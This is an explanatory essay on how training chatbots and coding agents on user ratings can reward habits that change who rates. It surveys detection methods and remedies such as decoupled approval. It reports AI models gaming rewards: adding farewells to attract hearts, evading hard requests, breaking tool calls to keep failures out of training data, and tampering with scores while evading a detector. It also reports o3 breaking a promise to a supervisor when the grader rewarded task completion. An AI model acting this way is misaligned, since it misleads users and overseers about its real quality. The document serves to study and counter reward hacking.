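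A developer can also have the product ask for a rating on a random sample of outputs. The product should choose the sample after the model writes its reply, so that the model can't treat those replies differently. If the request raises the response rate from 1% to 20%, the worst-case range for satisfaction shrinks from 99 percentage points to 80. That is still very wide, so the main benefit comes from comparing outputs with and without a request.

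In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) used this kind of comparison in a survey about work during Norway's 2020 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults and randomly varied the payment for taking part. Higher payments brought in more people. If respondents were typical, the average answers should have been the same at every payment level, but they differed substantially. Official records on the whole sample confirmed that participants and non-participants had different outcomes at work, even after adjusting for the characteristics researchers usually record.

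Suppose a chatbot product chooses at random which outputs to request ratings for. Without a request, 80% of ratings are positive, and with one, 65% are. Because the choice was random, the two groups of outputs should be equally good on average. So the people who rate without being asked are happier than those who rate only when asked, unless the request itself put people in a worse mood.

Equal percentages would be weaker evidence that ratings are representative. Dutz and colleagues found that some non-participants had seen the invitation and declined, while others had probably never seen it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so payments and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite ways. Chatbot users may also include people who ignore the rating buttons and people who have never noticed them. A more prominent button would mostly reach those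 who hadn't noticed it, and would reveal little about those who ignore it.

The Norwegian results also suggest that collecting more responses may not reduce bias. Higher payments drew in people who were even less like the non-participants than the earlier volunteers were, so the bias grew as participation rose. Some widely used weighting methods increased the bias further. Several methods that allow for unrecorded differences, including selection models, gave very wide ranges or estimates far from the official records. A new model that distinguished the two kinds of non-participant did better, but Dutz and colleagues had developed it after studying the same survey.

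Random requests can also help show whether a new version of a model elicits ratings. Suppose that, without a request, the old version gets 8 thumbs-up per 1,000 outputs and the new one gets 12, while with a request both get 130. The new version's lead disappears when the product asks for a rating, which suggests that the lead came mostly from the new version reminding users to rate. If users liked the new version better, some of its lead would probably remain among the much larger number who respond to a request.

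This comparison would miss a habit that works in some other way. A user the chatbot has just flattered may feel more obliged to answer the product's request for a rating, and may rate more generously. Frequent requests can also annoy people and teach them to dismiss them, so the sample has to be small.

### Checking outputs that nobody rated

The most direct way to learn about unrated outputs is to examine a random sample of them. The developer can ask the users who received them for ratings, or have someone else grade them.

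Coppock and colleagues combine follow-up questions with worst-case bounds. Researchers pick some non-respondents at random, try hard to reach them, and apply the bounds only to those who still don't answer. If 1% of users rate without prompting and 70% of the follow-up sample answer, the worst-case range is about 30 percentage points wide (0.99 × 0.30). If 75% of the people who answer the follow-up are satisfied, then between 53% and 82% of all users are satisfied, apart from sampling error, compared with the original range of 0.8% to 99.8%. If the developer also assumes that at least four-fifths of those still missing are as satisfied on average as those who answered the follow-up, the range narrows to between 71% and 77%.

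A few hundred people would be enough for a rough estimate, because the effort put into reaching each person matters more than the sample size. When Coppock and colleagues made their simulated sample 100 times larger, sampling error shrank but the worst-case range did not.

This method assumes outcome stability, which means that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given at first. A payment could violate this assumption by making people more generous. A delay could also violate it, because a programmer who liked a fix on Monday might have found by Thursday that it had broken something else. The later rating may be a better guide to quality, but it isn't the one the programmer would have given at first.

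Outside graders can examine outputs without bothering users. With 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, the margin of error is about 3 points, small enough to notice if a version's ratings rose while the quality of its unrated outputs fell. But that sample would contain only about five examples of a habit that affects 0.5% of outputs. A developer worried about evasion should sample more heavily from difficult requests, where a model has the most to gain by avoiding a rating.

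Because human graders are expensive, many developers would use a language model instead. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a weakness in that approach. They gave a model flawed answers to improve, once with a user's complaint and once without it. Some flaws came from real conversations. The researchers planted others, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then picked the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the flaw, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better.

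| Model that revised the answers | Planted flaws: judge preferred the fixed answer | Real complaints: judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 80.9% | 54% |

The judge could declare a tie, so the other cases include ties as well as wrong choices. The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted flaws, because a language model also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed well with human checks for planted flaws (kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but poorly for real complaints (0.24).

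Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model was worse at judging flaws it couldn't fix without help. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the flaw without the complaint, and 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. A grader that resembles the model under test will therefore tend to miss the failures that the model can't recognise. A chatbot that had learned to give plausible, evasive answers to hard questions might pass such an audit. Graders would be more likely to catch these failures if they could see what happened next, such as whether the code ran or whether the user asked the same question again.

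### Comparing the response rates of two versions

To test whether a new version changes the response rate, the developer can have the old and new versions each reply to the same prompt, and show the user one reply at random. This keeps differences in the prompts from affecting the result. A version's early replies affect what the user asks later, so it's safest to randomize each message separately or count only the first reply in each conversation.

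Counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down separately helps. If the response rates r₊ and r₋ stay the same, better answers raise the number of thumbs-up and lower the number of thumbs-down, because more users are satisfied and fewer are dissatisfied. Suppose that, per million outputs, thumbs-up rise from 800 to 1,000 and thumbs-down from 200 to 250. A change in the share of satisfied users can't by itself increase both counts, so at least one of the two groups must have become more willing to respond. If both counts fall, at least one group has become less willing.

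One exception is a version that delights some users and infuriates others, since people with strong feelings are more likely to click. The test also misses a model that discourages complaints while encouraging praise, because the ratings then change just as they would if the answers had improved. It can't be used on hearts, because they give users no way to register a bad opinion.

Low response rates make these comparisons expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change r in a response rate p, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs approximately

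n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

outputs, as long as the change is small. At a response rate of 0.1%, about what Meta had for hearts, detecting a 5% relative change takes about 6.3 million outputs per version. That means telling roughly 6,300 ratings apart from 6,600.

| Response rate | To detect a 2% change | To detect a 5% change | To detect a 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 million | 6.3 million | 1.6 million |
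| 1% | 3.9 million | 620,000 | 160,000 |
| 20% | 160,000 | 25,000 | 6,300 |

The bottom row shows what a developer could detect if requesting ratings at random raised the response rate to 20%. That test would detect changes in how people respond when asked for a rating, which may differ from changes in how often they rate unprompted.

These figures assume that every output is independent. In practice a few people leave many of the ratings, so the number of outputs required is higher. If each user contributes ten outputs and the correlation between one user's outputs is 0.1, the requirement nearly doubles, from 6.3 million to about 12 million. A large chatbot can collect that much data quickly, but a specialised tool with a few thousand users can't. Splitting the data by topic or type of user multiplies the requirement again, and a developer may need to do so because an increase in ratings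 on easy questions can hide a decrease on hard ones.

### Looking for the habits themselves

A developer can detect a change with far less data by counting features of the model's text than by counting ratings, because every output provides an observation whether or not anyone rates it. In Meta's experiment, the smaller weight on hearts raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0%. Detecting a change that large would take about 1,300 replies per version, while detecting the accompanying 9.7% rise in hearts with the same reliability would take about 1.7 million.

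The developer should count farewells, requests for ratings, clarifying questions, refusals and failed tool calls, and compare versions on the same prompts. For agents, it should also track how often they attempt the work, as Cursor did when it noticed that Composer was editing less code. A rise in clarifying questions is harmless if the extra questions respond to ambiguous requests, so the developer should count questions about clear requests separately. It should also count failed calls separately for easy and hard tasks, because accidental errors would be distributed differently from errors that remove likely failures from the data.

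Counting finds only the habits a developer has thought to look for. "Bye" is easy to count, but the cheerful tone of Meta's chatbot is harder to measure. A developer can search more broadly by training a model on old data to predict which outputs get ratings, then running it on the new version's replies to old prompts. If the predicted response rate rises, the new version is producing more of whatever attracted ratings before. The developer can read the replies with the largest increases to see what changed. Meta's heart predictor could do this, though it would miss a new habit that was rare in the old data.

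Neither approach can show why a habit became more common. To test the cause, the developer has to train versions of the model that differ only in how much weight ratings get in training, as Meta did with hearts. Unit tests like those of Krueger and colleagues take fewer resources, but they examine the training method in a toy setting and provide little evidence about what a particular chatbot has learned.

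Once a developer has found a suspicious habit, removing it at random is a good way to test whether it affects ratings. For example, the product could delete the farewell from a random half of the replies that end in one, before users see them. The rest of the text stays the same, so any difference in how often users rate the replies comes from the farewell. If a farewell doubles the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the test needs about 23,500 replies in each group. With farewells in 2.8% of replies, the developer would collect enough from about 1.7 million replies. A follow-up survey of both groups could check whether users had valued the farewell. The method suits habits that occupy a separate sentence, but it doesn't work for an evasive answer, because deleting the evasion leaves no answer to rate.

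## How can training remove the incentive?

A developer who finds that farewells attract ratings can train the model to stop saying goodbye. But if training still rewards a higher response rate, the model may learn another habit with the same effect. A more lasting remedy is to change how training scores unrated outputs, who gives the ratings, or how much the ratings count.

### Predicting the missing ratings

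The response rate affects the expected score, c + e(m − c), unless c equals m. Mean ratings vary between outputs, so no single c can meet that condition for all of them, as the earlier example of the farewell and the evasion showed.

A separate c for each situation would not be enough either, because some replies to the same question are better than others. Many training algorithms already estimate the average score in each situation and use it as the baseline. But if the average rating is 0.1, a reply with a mean rating of 0.3 still gains from being rated more often, and one with a mean rating of −0.2 gains from being rated less often.

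The developer can instead predict a rating, g, for each unrated output. Let u be the average rating that the silent users would have given. The average opinion of everyone who saw the output is then v = e·m + (1 − e)·u, and the expected score is

e·m + (1 − e)·g = v + (1 − e)(g − u)

If the prediction is right, g equals u and the score is v, so a farewell can raise the score only by improving users' opinion of the reply.

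Because e is small, almost all of any error in g carries into the score. In the earlier example, a farewell raised the response rate from 2% to 6% and left the mean rating at 0.2. If the predictor overrates replies with farewells by 0.05, adding one raises the score by 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.047. This is still much better than scoring silence at 0, which made the farewell worth as much as raising the plain answer's mean rating from 0.2 to 0.6.

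A predictor trained only on volunteers' ratings estimates m, but the developer needs u. Such a predictor would still reward an apology that discourages unhappy users from complaining. To estimate u, the developer needs ratings from people who would normally stay silent. Randomised requests can provide some of these ratings. The developer also has to keep collecting them, because each new version of the model may behave in ways that the predictor's training data doesn't cover.

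### Keeping failures in the data

Software can recognise some failures, so they need no prediction. Developers can score crashes, empty replies and unfinished answers as failures, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls. This removes the incentive if the penalty is severe enough.

This penalty works only when software can detect that the model has avoided a rating. An evasive reply looks like any other text, and a clarifying question may be what the user needs. The model can also be penalized for failures it did not cause. If a server is down, for example, penalizing a failed call may teach the model to avoid a useful tool.

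Jackson and colleagues warn that a model can exploit any stage of the process, including how the company collects data, turns it into a signal and calculates the reward. Fixing one stage doesn't fix the others. For example, Composer's broken calls and excessive questions needed separate fixes.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) proposes a more general solution, for agents that can interfere with any feedback they receive. One of its examples is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Training on the answers could teach the assistant to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings.

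Their method separates the output that affects the world from the output that gets a rating. In each situation x, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an output y from the policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second output, y′, from the same policy.
3. It asks a supervisor how good y′ would have been in that situation.
4. It makes y′ more or less probable according to the supervisor's answer.

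The supervisor's rating, called approval, is meant to cover an output's long-term consequences as well as its immediate effect. The algorithm can therefore maximise each output's approval separately, without planning for later rewards.

Suppose the output that was carried out can corrupt the rating by adding some amount w. For example, the agent might press a button that adds 10 to every score. If δ(x, y′) is the supervisor's true approval of y′, the expected update is

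E[(δ(x, y′) + w) ∇log π(y′ | x)]

The algorithm drew y and y′ independently, and w depends only on what y did. The update therefore splits into two parts:

E[δ(x, y′) ∇log π(y′ | x)] + E[w] · E[∇log π(y′ | x)]

The last factor is zero, by the same identity that keeps baselines from biasing the update in ordinary training. The first part is the update training would have made without corruption.

For example, an agent might be equally likely to help, which deserves a rating of 1, or to press the button, which deserves 0. In ordinary training, helping scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, the agent has pressed the button before half of the ratings, regardless of which output the supervisor is judging. This raises both average scores by 5, to 6 for helping and 5 for pressing the button, which preserves the true difference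 of 1.

### Results with apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the agent's score, so the agent can change its score by pushing the blocks. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple was worth 10. The large apple was in a locked room, which the agent could open by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode.

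The table gives results for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and with policy gradients, the kind of algorithm analysed above. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the correct score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
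| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% rate for decoupled approval matches the rate for the agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so the tampering in those episodes was probably accidental. In a second set of agents, which used Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, but the two runs differed by less than three percentage points except under ordinary reinforcement learning.

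Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Switching from ordinary rewards to approval cut tampering from 78% to 18%, because an agent that does not plan for later rewards has no reason to look for the blocks. It moved them only when they lay on its way to the apples. This gain would probably not carry over to chatbots, since a chatbot's reply always comes just before the user decides whether to rate it, so most of the improvement there would have to come from decoupling.

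The method also depends on a good supervisor. In REALab, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to imagine the results of an action that nobody took, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder than judging a real one.

The proof fails if an output raises the ratings of outputs like itself more than those of other outputs. Uesato and colleagues call such outputs "self-aggrandizing." A chatbot's warm farewell might be self-aggrandizing if it persuaded users that good replies end warmly. The researchers suspect that the method still works if such outputs are rare enough, but they leave proving this to future work.

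### Extending the proof to missing ratings

The same argument works for missing ratings under certain conditions. The extension below is original and untested.

Suppose a user receives reply y, and this reply alone determines whether the user agrees to give a rating. The probability is e(x, y). The user then rates a different reply, y′, which the algorithm drew independently, and the average rating is m(x, y′). If silence scores c, the expected update is

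E[(e(x, y)·m(x, y′) + (1 − e(x, y))·c) ∇log π(y′ | x)]

Let ē(x) be the average response rate in situation x across all the replies the policy might give. Because y and y′ are independent, the update becomes

ē(x) · E[m(x, y′) ∇log π(y′ | x)] + (1 − ē(x)) · c · E[∇log π(y′ | x)]

The second part is again zero, which leaves the update the developer would get if everyone responded, multiplied by the average response rate. The update's direction in each situation is unchanged, and the value of silence no longer matters. Discarding the unrated cases gives the same result, because the baseline cancels too.

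For example, suppose a model attempts a hard task half the time and evades it half the time. Users rate 8% of attempts and 0.5% of evasions, so the average response rate is 4.25%. Users who compare the two would rate the attempt −0.2 and the evasion −0.4.

| Reply | Ordinary training, silence scores 0 | Decoupled training, silence scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | −0.016 | −0.0085 |
| Evasion | −0.002 | −0.017 |

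Ordinary training favours the evasion because few people rate it. Decoupled training favours the attempt because both replies get the same average response rate.

The response rate still affects how much each situation counts. If users respond to 5% of emotional conversations and 0.5% of coding questions, each emotional conversation has ten times as much influence on the model as each coding question. The developer could divide each rating's weight by the average response rate for that kind of situation, which is easier to estimate than a separate rate for every reply.

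The result also assumes that y does not change how the people who respond would rank the possible replies. It doesn't matter if y attracts people who rate everything generously, because their generosity is another additive corruption and cancels out. But if y attracts people who particularly like chatty replies, their ratings will push the model towards chattiness.

Decoupling fails in an ordinary chat because users can rate only what they have seen. The reply they rate is the same one that determined whether they submitted a rating, so y′ = y, and the expected score is again c + e(m − c). Showing users a second reply to rate would solve this only if they committed to rating it before seeing it and then did so, because otherwise its wording could still affect whether they submitted a rating.

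A coding agent might come closer by implementing one solution in the user's project and another in a copy, then asking the user to rate the one in the copy. This would roughly double the computation and require users to review work they don't need. Having someone other than the user rate the second reply is simpler.

### Raters who do not choose what to rate

The developer can pick outputs at random after the model has written them and pay people to rate every output picked. The response rate is then 100%, so the expected score is c + 1·(m − c) = m. The wording of an output can no longer affect whether it gets rated.

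This works only if raters rate every output they are given. If they can skip some, a model might gain from writing replies that are tedious to check. The gain would be small if raters skipped few outputs. With response rates between 90% and 100%, a model can gain at most a tenth of the gap between m and c on any reply by changing the response rate.

Collecting ratings from paid raters also takes fewer outputs. At a response rate of 2%, a developer needs about 50,000 outputs to get 1,000 ratings from users, while paid raters can supply 1,000 ratings from 1,000 outputs. But the developer has to pay them and show them users' conversations.

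Independent raters don't stop the model from influencing the mean rating. They may still prefer flattering or confident answers, and they often can't tell whether a reply solved the user's problem. Their priorities may also differ from users' priorities.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of such a gap. The researchers used GPT-4 as the outside judge and had it choose between an ordinary answer and one written to suit a particular user's stated preferences. Without a list of those preferences, GPT-4 often chose the ordinary answer. With a checklist of them, its choices matched the user's preferences more closely. The task was hard for people too. In a similar comparison with checklists, human experts agreed with one another only 63% of the time.

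Giving raters the user's later comments would make them better informed. But only some users choose to comment, and the model may have influenced that choice. It is safer to use independent ratings to train and check the predictor that fills in scores for silent users. This requires far fewer paid ratings than scoring all of the training data.

### Giving user ratings less weight

Developers can also keep users' ratings but limit how much they count. When it announced the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback," as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Giving such feedback less weight reduces the pressure to attract ratings, but any weight above zero still rewards a habit that attracts hearts without reducing helpfulness.

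A standard result roughly predicts how much a lower weight should help. When training penalizes moving away from the original model, it multiplies a habit's odds by an amount that grows exponentially with the weight on the reward. Cutting the weight to a third should therefore replace the multiplier with its cube root. In Meta's experiment, a weight of 0.3 raised the odds of a reply containing "bye" about fourfold. A weight of 0.1 should have raised them by a factor of about 1.6, putting "bye" in 1.1% of replies. The actual share was 2.0%, so the lower weight gave less protection than the formula predicts.

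Meta's training method may explain the difference. It moved the model towards the highest-scoring of four replies, which depends on the ranking of the scores and not on the gaps between them. Meta also paired each reward model with its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward could limit farewells on the heart prompts only indirectly, through what the model learned on other prompts.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, which they did not test, that would give the model credit for predicted hearts only if its reply also scored high on helpfulness. They expect the helpfulness model to score a goodbye highly when a user is leaving but not when it is repeated for no reason. This check would be useful because their heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

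Three invented replies show what the condition would and would not prevent. Suppose hearts count only when the helpfulness score is at least 1.0.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Do hearts count? |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | Yes |
| Good answer with an unnecessary farewell | 1.4 | Yes |
| Goodbye in reply to a greeting | 0.3 | No |

The condition removes the reward for the pointless goodbye but keeps it for the unnecessary farewell. It also does little for hard tasks. If an honest attempt scores 0.8 and an evasive answer 0.6, hearts don't count for either, so the model can't learn from users' reactions which is better.

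Another option is to penalise known habits. Uesato and colleagues' experiment with a tampering detector shows how this can fail. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. A chatbot penalised for saying "bye" might similarly learn to wish people a wonderful day instead. The researchers recommend combining a detector with a method that removes the incentive, and they note that developers can also use a detector to decide whether to release a model.

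A developer could go further and use hearts only to decide which version to release. This greatly weakens the incentive, though the choice can still favour versions that write farewells. Han and colleagues recommend also checking helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because their heart model mainly measures positive tone.

### Learning from what users write next

People often reveal what they think of a reply in their next message. Nam and colleagues used this to get more feedback on Google's coding assistant. They had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message in about 36,000 turns from 372 programmers. When a message seemed negative, a second step separated the programmer's own words from any pasted error logs, which the classifier tended to misclassify as complaints.

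About 8% of turns had a follow-up message with a positive or negative tone, over 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier's labels matched those of human reviewers 75% of the time, and more often for negative messages (85%) than for positive ones (69%).

The 75% match for neutral messages may matter more, because the classifier labelled about three quarters of all turns neutral. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, it would have missed a positive or negative tone in about 19% of all turns, more than twice as many as it found. This estimate is rough because the reviewers checked only about 50 messages in each category.

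Shi and colleagues found a similar amount of feedback in conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as correcting an error or asking for a revision.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,447 | 13,582 | 148,715 |
| Messages | 8,186 | 27,711 | 628,467 |

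Shi and colleagues report signals in 12.8% of conversations, the sum of the first two figures divided by the total. The true share is slightly lower if some conversations contained both kinds of signal. For individual messages, the share is at most 5.7%. GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers fairly well about satisfaction (kappa 0.69) and less well about dissatisfaction (0.50).

The researchers turned this feedback into training data. When a reply left a user dissatisfied, they treated it as the worse answer, then had a language model summarise what the user wanted and write a better answer. This produced 20,281 examples, and smaller models trained on such data improved on standard benchmarks and in comparisons based on users' stated preferences.

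The models in that study could not influence the feedback because it came from earlier conversations with ChatGPT. If a developer repeatedly retrained a model on its own conversations, the model could influence the feedback. Only replies that drew a reaction would enter the data, so a reply that left users disappointed but silent would never become an example of what to avoid.

Follow-up messages therefore reduce the number of turns without feedback but don't remove the incentive. Even at Google, about 92% of turns had no detectable reaction. In the worst case, the share of satisfied users would still be uncertain by 92 percentage points, compared with 99.4 when using thumbs ratings alone.

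A model could influence these signals in several ways:

- It could end the conversation early. Nobody sends a message after the last reply, so Nam and colleagues' method could not score about one reply in six. A goodbye could move a poor answer into that group.
- It could invite thanks. Shi and colleagues count gratitude and a positive end to the conversation as signs of satisfaction, and a warm farewell encourages both.
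- It could discourage revisions. A request for changes counts as dissatisfaction, even when the user is simply refining a good draft. A model might learn to present its first attempt as final.
- It could delay complaints. A coding assistant that confidently says a problem is fixed may get a thank-you before the user has run the code.

Some signals are harder for a model to influence. Whether an agent's edits stay in the user's code, for example, depends more on the quality of the work than on how the agent describes it, although the agent can also improve this signal by avoiding risky edits. Combining several signals would help if a habit that improved one tended to worsen another. For example, saying goodbye might prompt users to thank the model but lead to fewer completed tasks.

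Reading users' messages for this purpose also intrudes on their privacy. Unlike people who click a rating button, those who complain in a chat may not realise that the company will score their words as feedback.

### Written rules

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior." OpenAI released the current version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

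According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people need them most. Under the same passage, the model should also consider how a user might respond after learning more or having time to think, but should not treat its guess about what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. This bears directly on training with user ratings, because the user's considered response is closer to an output's true quality than to its chance of getting a quick thumbs-up.

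Mowshowitz also describes a new section on human oversight, under which the model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, make its actions easy to follow, and report any evidence that oversight has been compromised. An agent that followed these rules would not break a tool call to keep a failure out of its training data. The rules are less clear about habits the model has no reason to see as a problem, such as frequent goodbyes. The warning about approval also applies more obviously to flattery than to a reply that makes people less likely to click a rating.

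Rules can't remove an incentive that is still in the reward. If the company trains a model to follow a rule against seeking approval and also rewards it for hearts, the two kinds of training conflict. *Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document and promises to be open about such gaps, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models.

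*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how a model behaves when it believes that its developer values one thing and its grader rewards another. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 describes the study in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to edit a file, then found that it could not finish the task without editing it.

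A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it mostly chose what the grader was supposed to reward over what the leaders were supposed to value. o3 is an old model and this was a single artificial test, but the result is a good reason not to rely on written rules when the reward conflicts with them.

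Rules are still useful as a standard. Developers can use them to decide which habits to look for, and outsiders can use them to hold a company to account. But a rule that was too broad would do harm. If it discouraged all requests for feedback, an assistant might stop asking whether a repair had worked.

### Comparing the remedies

The clearest results from deployed language models come from Cursor's repairs to Composer's scoring and Meta's test of different weights on hearts. Nam and colleagues studied real users of a deployed assistant, but only measured the tone of follow-up messages and did not train on it.

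| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a rating for each unrated output | The gain from a higher or lower response rate, if the predictions hold for silent users | Errors in the predictions | Regular ratings from people who would normally stay silent | Small simulated worlds |
| Scoring recognisable failures as failures | The gain from crashing or breaking a tool call | Evasive replies and needless questions | Some penalties for accidents | Deployed coding agent (Cursor) |
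| Decoupled approval | The gain from corrupting all ratings equally and, in theory, from changing who responds | Outputs that raise ratings of similar outputs | A second output, and a supervisor who can judge it | Simulated worlds |
| Independent raters | The gain from changing who responds | Flattery, and differences between raters and users | Pay and privacy | Common in chatbot training, but seldom as a test of this problem |
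| Less weight on user ratings | Part of the pressure to attract ratings | Any habit that costs little helpfulness | Less learning from users | Deployed chatbot (Meta) |
| Counting hearts only for helpful replies | The gain from plainly unhelpful habits | Farewells added to good answers | Little learning from users on hard tasks | Proposed by Han and colleagues, who did not test it |
| Using the tone of follow-up messages | Some of the silence | Early endings, invited thanks and delayed complaints | Privacy and classification errors | Measured at Google; used to train small models by Shi and colleagues |
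| Written rules | Nothing in the reward itself | The whole incentive, unless training also changes | Rules that are too broad may block useful questions | Part of how OpenAI and Anthropic guide deployed models, with no separate measure of the effect on ratings |
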